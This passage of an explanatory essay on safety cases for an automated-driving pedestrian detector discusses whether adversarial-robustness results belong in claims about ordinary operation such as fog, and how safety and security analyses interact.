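Pavlitska and colleagues favour a joint analysis because the same sensitivity to small changes can cause accidents and let attackers fool the network. Evidence from random noise supports this reasoning for small changes, but much less for fog or a new city. A joint analysis is also useful where accidents and successful attacks have different causes. For example, they recommend adversarial training against stickers that fool the network, but this training can reduce accuracy in fog. A security team that never sees the fog results might make the detector less safe without noticing.

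Putting accidents and attacks under separate headings also creates problems when nobody knows the cause. If a detector misses a pedestrian because of an odd mark on the road, the company may be unable to tell whether somebody painted it to deceive cars, but the car needs to slow down either way. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper by a dozen car manufacturers and suppliers, covers safety and security together. A security specialist reads it as an argument for fitting cybersecurity into the industry's established safety work, in *Safety and Security in Automated Driving* on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

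The case for putting accidents and attacks under separate headings is that engineers estimate and manage the two risks differently. Attacks lack the fairly stable frequency of fog, so results from attack tests may need updating more often. A company can also tell drivers not to use a system in thick fog, but it can't manage the risk of attacks with a similar instruction.

If accidents and attacks share a heading, a good adversarial score could also hide poor performance in bad weather. For example, a summary might describe model B as "robust" even though it fails in fog. With separate headings, the company has to report the fog result if the standard for accidental failures requires a test in fog.

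Engineers can analyse the risks together and still report them separately. Pavlitska and colleagues' workflow starts from one description of the perception system but produces separate safety and security goals. *Lost in Vagueness* distinguishes the robustness "of what" (the performance to be maintained) from the robustness "to what" (the change it must withstand), which would help whether or not engineers analyse the risks together. The paper argues that the relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the model, and that a standard for all sectors leaves too much room for arbitrary choices. For example, a roadside camera in a foggy valley and a program that sorts job applications both have to meet Article 15(4), but they need very different tests.

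## Whether adversarial evidence belongs in a claim about ordinary operation

An attack test on the pedestrian detector might measure the share of photographs on which every attack failed. Before the engineer can use that number in a safety case, somebody has to explain what it supports and why. A safety case has to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment" (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, 2026). Evidence about inputs from outside that environment, such as images that only an attacker would produce, needs an argument that connects it to the environment.

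### Claims, arguments and evidence

In safety case templates for the consultancy Adelard, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use three elements:

- A claim is a statement about a property of the system.
- Evidence is a fact, such as a test result.
- An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

No single test can support a claim as broad as "the car is acceptably safe", so engineers break it into narrower claims. For example, *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for driving perception, starts with the requirement that a car stop when a pedestrian is crossing and derives a requirement that the detector locate pedestrians to within 50 cm.

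Each step also needs a side claim, which explains why the evidence is enough. Suppose the claim is that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians in light fog, and the evidence is a test in which it missed one of 5,000 pedestrians in such fog. The side claim is that the test photographs represent the fog in which the car will drive. If the evidence is instead that PGD failed to fool the detector on 60% of clear photographs, the side claim is much harder to defend, because it has to be that resistance to PGD in clear weather implies few misses in fog.

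The Adelard templates also record reasons for doubt, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as the detector repeatedly missing a pedestrian in light fog. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as all the foggy photographs coming from one street.

Writing out every step of a safety argument can expose gaps. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) translated an argument about imprecise pedestrian locations into statements for a theorem prover and found that it lacked some necessary claims.

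A detector's safety case can also leave out attacks. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. The case contains 34 items of evidence, even though SMIRK is meant for a very narrow range of conditions. Borg and colleagues left out security because ISO 21448, the standard they worked from, excludes attacks. Four main arguments support including adversarial results anyway.

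### Adversarial robustness as a proxy

The most ambitious argument treats the adversarial score as a substitute for tests in natural conditions. Ford and colleagues suggested that improvements in adversarial robustness should "go hand in hand" with improvements under more realistic corruptions. Applied to the pedestrian detector, the argument has three premises:

1. The detector has high adversarial robustness.
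2. Among models of equal ordinary accuracy, those with higher adversarial robustness make fewer errors in the conditions that the claim covers.
3. The detector is similar enough to those models for the same relation to hold.

The engineer can test the first premise, although a stronger attack may lower the score. The second premise is reasonable for random noise and neighbouring video frames, but not for fog, reduced contrast or a new city. The third can fail even for noise, as it did for the adversarially trained MNIST model.

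Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the detector probably does better than a less robust one, while the claim about fog needs a miss rate. To turn that comparison into a miss rate, the engineer would have to test similar detectors on labelled photographs of real fog. But with those photographs, the engineer could measure this detector's miss rate directly.

A proxy is more useful during development. If earlier comparisons show that an easy-to-run adversarial test ranks versions of the detector in the same order as a fog test, the engineer can use it to reject weak versions early, though the final version still needs the fog test.

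### Adversarial robustness as a bound

A proof that the detector is correct everywhere within ε of an image also covers sensor noise that stays within ε. The proof can therefore support a claim about ordinary operation without relying on a correlation between adversarial and natural robustness across models. But the claim also needs separate evidence that the noise stays within ε.

Suppose the detector is proven robust to changes of up to 8 brightness levels per value. The camera records a million pixels with three colour values each, and its noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 level. The chance that any of the 3 million values in a frame moves by more than 8 levels is about four in a billion, so the proof covers practically every frame. If the noise doubles to 2 levels at dusk, about 190 values per frame move by more than 8 levels, and the proof covers practically none. The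 detector may still work well at dusk, but the proof no longer shows that it does.

The engineer can check the premise by recording many frames of each of several still scenes. Averaging the frames of one scene removes nearly all the noise, so each frame's difference from that average shows how large its noise is. Repeating this at different light levels and sensor temperatures would show the conditions under which the bound applies.

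The result would be a narrow claim about ordinary operation, such as that in a stated share of daylight scenes, sensor noise does not cause misses. The claim would not extend to fog, and for images the coverage bound is too loose to usefully limit the overall failure rate.

### Defects that ordinary conditions could also trigger

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that errors found by attackers "are still just errors", and consider them worth removing if possible. A successful attack proves that the detector can fail, but the failure matters in ordinary operation only if some ordinary condition triggers the same weakness often enough to affect the miss rate. A pixel attack usually provides no evidence that any ordinary condition triggers the weakness, or of how often. Model A, for example, had an error very close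 to every image but rarely missed anyone.

Attacks with visible objects are more informative. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash could simply knock over a stop sign. Even without an attacker, a car has to handle signs blown over by wind, junctions with missing signs, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moving one object in the background sometimes made a detector miss other objects.

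To connect an attack to ordinary operation, the engineer has to reproduce the failure without the attacker. Suppose a pattern designed for the attack hides a coat's wearer from the detector. The engineer can photograph people in ordinary patterned coats and in plain coats, then compare the miss rates. If the detector misses more people in patterned coats, the attack has exposed a weakness that also affects ordinary operation, and the engineer has measured how often it occurs. If not, the attack is evidence only for the security claim.

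In the Adelard templates, a successful attack could be a defeater for a claim about ordinary operation. Bloomfield and colleagues list insufficient stability as a possible defeater for a machine learning sensor, and suggest testing for it with small changes such as added noise. A failed attack is much less useful. It doesn't remove any doubt about fog, for example, because it searched only small changes to clear images.

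### Attacks as a foreseeable hazard

The remaining argument is that a safety case can't ignore attacks on the car, because they may injure people. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium of manufacturers, suppliers, consultants and academics, supports this view. Its top-level claim is that the company has taken all appropriate measures to prevent the vehicle from harming people. Those measures include following the car industry's cybersecurity standard as well as its safety standards. The paper also lists malicious actors, such as thieves, among the people who may come into contact with the vehicle.

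The safety case for the whole vehicle therefore needs a part about attacks, but an attack result is still not evidence about performance in fog. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a security claim would need different lower-level claims.

An adversarial score could enter a combined failure rate if the engineer knew how often attacks occur. If attackers alter a fraction *a* of images, overall accuracy is

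(1 − *a*) × accuracy without an attack + *a* × accuracy under attack.

Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network ordinarily, with 95.2% accuracy, and another adversarially, with 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack. If the ordinary network fails on every attacked image, the adversarially trained one is more accurate overall only when attackers alter more than about 15% of images.

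Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison of three models. One defended model was better than the undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A second defended model was never the best choice, although it was more robust than the undefended model and more accurate on unattacked images than the first defended model.

These thresholds help a company decide whether a defence is worth its cost, but they don't show how often attacks happen. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, argues that it is usually too optimistic to assume attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are.

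For a security claim, the engineer doesn't need to know *a*, but does need evidence that a real attacker could make the tested changes and would have a reason to.

### Who would make only small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences made much the same assumption. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small norm-bounded budget. They asked which real attackers work under such a limit, and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

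- A change that nobody can distinguish from the original. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real example.
- Any change that preserves the content. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers will tolerate it.
- Any input that doesn't look suspicious, such as a disguise that has to get past both a face recognition camera and security guards.
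- Any input that carries a particular message or function, as with spam and malware.
- Any input at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone doesn't care how strange the image looks.

An attacker may be able to cause an error without altering any images. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary images make this attack easier.

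They also tested the adversarially trained MNIST model, which was then the best defence against small changes to that dataset's images. When an attack could alter the background freely but had to leave the digit clear, the model's accuracy fell to zero. When they instead drew random lines across the images, it took a median of six tries to cause an error.

One reply is that the norm ball, the set of all changes within ε, sets a minimum requirement and was never meant to describe a realistic attacker. If a change is too small to see, the correct answer stays the same, so a good model should give the same answer. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow and two co-authors introduced the test as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems. So far, the best solutions seem not to have done so.

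Whether robustness within the norm ball is a minimum requirement depends on the attacker. Someone who uploads image files can alter every pixel slightly, so a model that fails against small changes will also fail against this attacker's larger ones. Someone who puts up a poster beside a road can't alter every pixel in the car's camera image, so a detector could resist every poster and still fail the norm test. Robustness within the norm ball isn't a minimum requirement for ordinary operation either, as model A shows.

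### A pair of claims for the pedestrian detector

The engineer can avoid mixing the two kinds of evidence by writing two claims. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Ordinary operation | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians within 40 metres | At 95% or more of crossings, no poster that the tests produce makes the detector miss a pedestrian |
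| Cause of the change | Weather, light, streets, people, sensor noise | A person who knows the detector and wants it to fail |
| Permitted inputs | Unaltered daytime images from one city, with visibility of at least 150 metres | The same scenes with one printed poster of up to 1 square metre beside the crossing |
| Worst case or rate | Miss rate in each band of visibility | Worst poster found for each crossing |
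| Evidence | Labelled images of at least 3,000 pedestrians per band | Printed posters, designed against the detector, at about 60 randomly chosen crossings in clear weather and as many in fog |
| What reopens the claim | Retraining, a new camera, a new city, reports of missed pedestrians | Retraining, a new camera, a new attack method, signs that attackers use other means |

If the detector finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a band, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 there. With one miss, the same conclusion requires about 4,700 pedestrians. The bands need to be tested separately because an average over all weather would consist mostly of clear days and could hide a failure in light fog, like the fog that made the pale coat blend into the trees.

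Pedestrians may also need separate groups. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a description of the operating environment that lists only "people" can miss differences between children and adults that matter for safety.

Success at all 60 crossings would support the 95% figure in the security claim, but only for posters the team knew how to design. A better design method could overturn the result even if the detector and the roads stayed the same.

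A PGD score for pixel changes of up to 8/255 supports neither claim. It would be relevant to a third claim, about an attacker who can alter image data between the camera and the detector. The proof about sensor noise could support part of the claim about ordinary operation.

### When a security fix reopens the fog claim

Suppose the security team finds posters that hide pedestrians from the detector and retrains it against them. Retraining is on both lists of events that reopen a claim, so the engineer has to measure the detector's performance in fog again.

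Bloomfield and colleagues expect tests after retraining to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. Average accuracy is not enough to show this, because adversarial training can raise the average on corrupted images while lowering accuracy in fog. Training against posters may have different side effects from training against pixel changes, but the engineer has to test to find out.

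The engineer can run both versions on the same foggy photographs, if neither version was trained on them, and look at each pedestrian that only the old version finds. The new version also has to meet the limit of one miss in 1,000 in every band, however it compares with the old one.

Borg and colleagues learned from SMIRK that the formula for selecting a model involves important trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it. For example, a formula that adds the poster score to the fog score could select a detector that resists posters well but misses more people in fog than another version would.

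If the retrained detector fails the fog test, the company can restrict the car to clearer weather or try a different training method. It can also use defenses outside the network to protect against posters. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a phone that checks a face's depth as well as its picture. Radar could similarly help a car, since a poster designed to fool a camera might not affect radar.

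The same rule applies in the other direction. If the engineer retrains the detector to perform better in fog, the old poster results no longer apply, because they came from a different network.

### Where the two claims meet

Ordinary conditions and attacks can make the same components fail. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each find 90% of the objects (a recall of 0.9), a majority vote among them finds 99.1%. This improvement depends on the sensors failing independently. If fog blinds all five in 2% of encounters, the vote can't find more than 98%, however good the sensors are the rest of the time. An attack that makes all five miss objects has the same effect.

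One remedy is a guard, a simpler system that monitors the sensor and can start a safe response. Bloomfield and colleagues describe guards that monitor the environment (for bad weather, for example), the sensor's internal state, and its outputs. But a guard that uses the same camera as the detector may fail along with it, in fog or under attack. An output guard can also miss a sudden error if the wrong output looks acceptable. For example, it may not react when a pedestrian disappears from the detector's output, because an empty crossing is normal.

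An attacker can also exploit bad weather. Adversarially trained models are usually easier to attack in fog than in clear conditions, so the security claim includes poster tests in fog. If visibility falls below 150 metres, neither claim applies, and the car needs another way to stay safe.

Hawkins and colleagues include this situation in their main safety argument, which has one branch for operation inside the defined conditions and another for operation outside them. The second branch requires evidence that the car can recognise the boundary, cross it safely and follow a strategy that minimises risk. In thick fog, for example, the car could slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see, which would help whether or not an attacker was waiting for the fog.

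An attacker could also trigger a fallback on purpose. A poster that looks like a pedestrian might make cars brake hard on a fast road. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that even without an attacker, a guard that intervenes too readily can make the system less effective. The engineer therefore needs evidence about false alarms for both claims, as well as evidence that the fallback works when needed.

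### The case for joint analysis

These connections are the best reason to analyse safety and security together. Two teams working separately could each assume that the other's guard will catch a failure, without noticing that both guards use the same camera. MISRA similarly warns that safe parts can still make an unsafe vehicle, and that one organisation's invalid assumptions about another's work can undermine an overall safety claim.

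In their joint risk assessment of April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues considered how each of five limitations of neural networks could cause an accident and how an attacker could exploit it. The limitations are poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and poor robustness.

For inefficiency, the hazard is that slow processing delays braking, and the threat is that an attacker uses flickering lights to slow it further. Measuring the longest delay under rapidly changing scenes could therefore serve both the hazard and threat analyses, provided the test includes scenes an attacker would choose. Pixel attacks and fog produce such different inputs that each analysis needs its own test.

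How much a limitation matters can also depend on whether the concern is safety or security. Pavlitska and colleagues consider implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in the air, a fairly small safety problem but a larger security problem. A team that looked only at accidents might give such outputs too little attention.

A joint analysis doesn't require a single ranking of risks. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based their risk levels on their own judgement, not on incident data. *Navigating Security and Safety Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Rahim, Ali and Barabady, 2025) does use a single ranking. It rates adversarial attacks on cameras as highly likely and in need of immediate action, and failures to detect pedestrians in low light as moderately likely and a lower priority. For the attacks, it cites security research and reported cases. Such research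 can show that an attack is possible, but not that attacks are more common than missed pedestrians at night, so a company that followed the ranking could spend its money on the wrong problem.

A joint analysis is more useful for tracing how a fix for one problem affects another. The procedure of Pavlitska and colleagues would be stronger if it also checked each security countermeasure against the safety goals and each safety measure against the known attacks. Under the SACE process, engineers already return to earlier stages when a design decision creates a new hazard. For the pedestrian detector, they would repeat the fog test before putting any version retrained to resist posters into a car.
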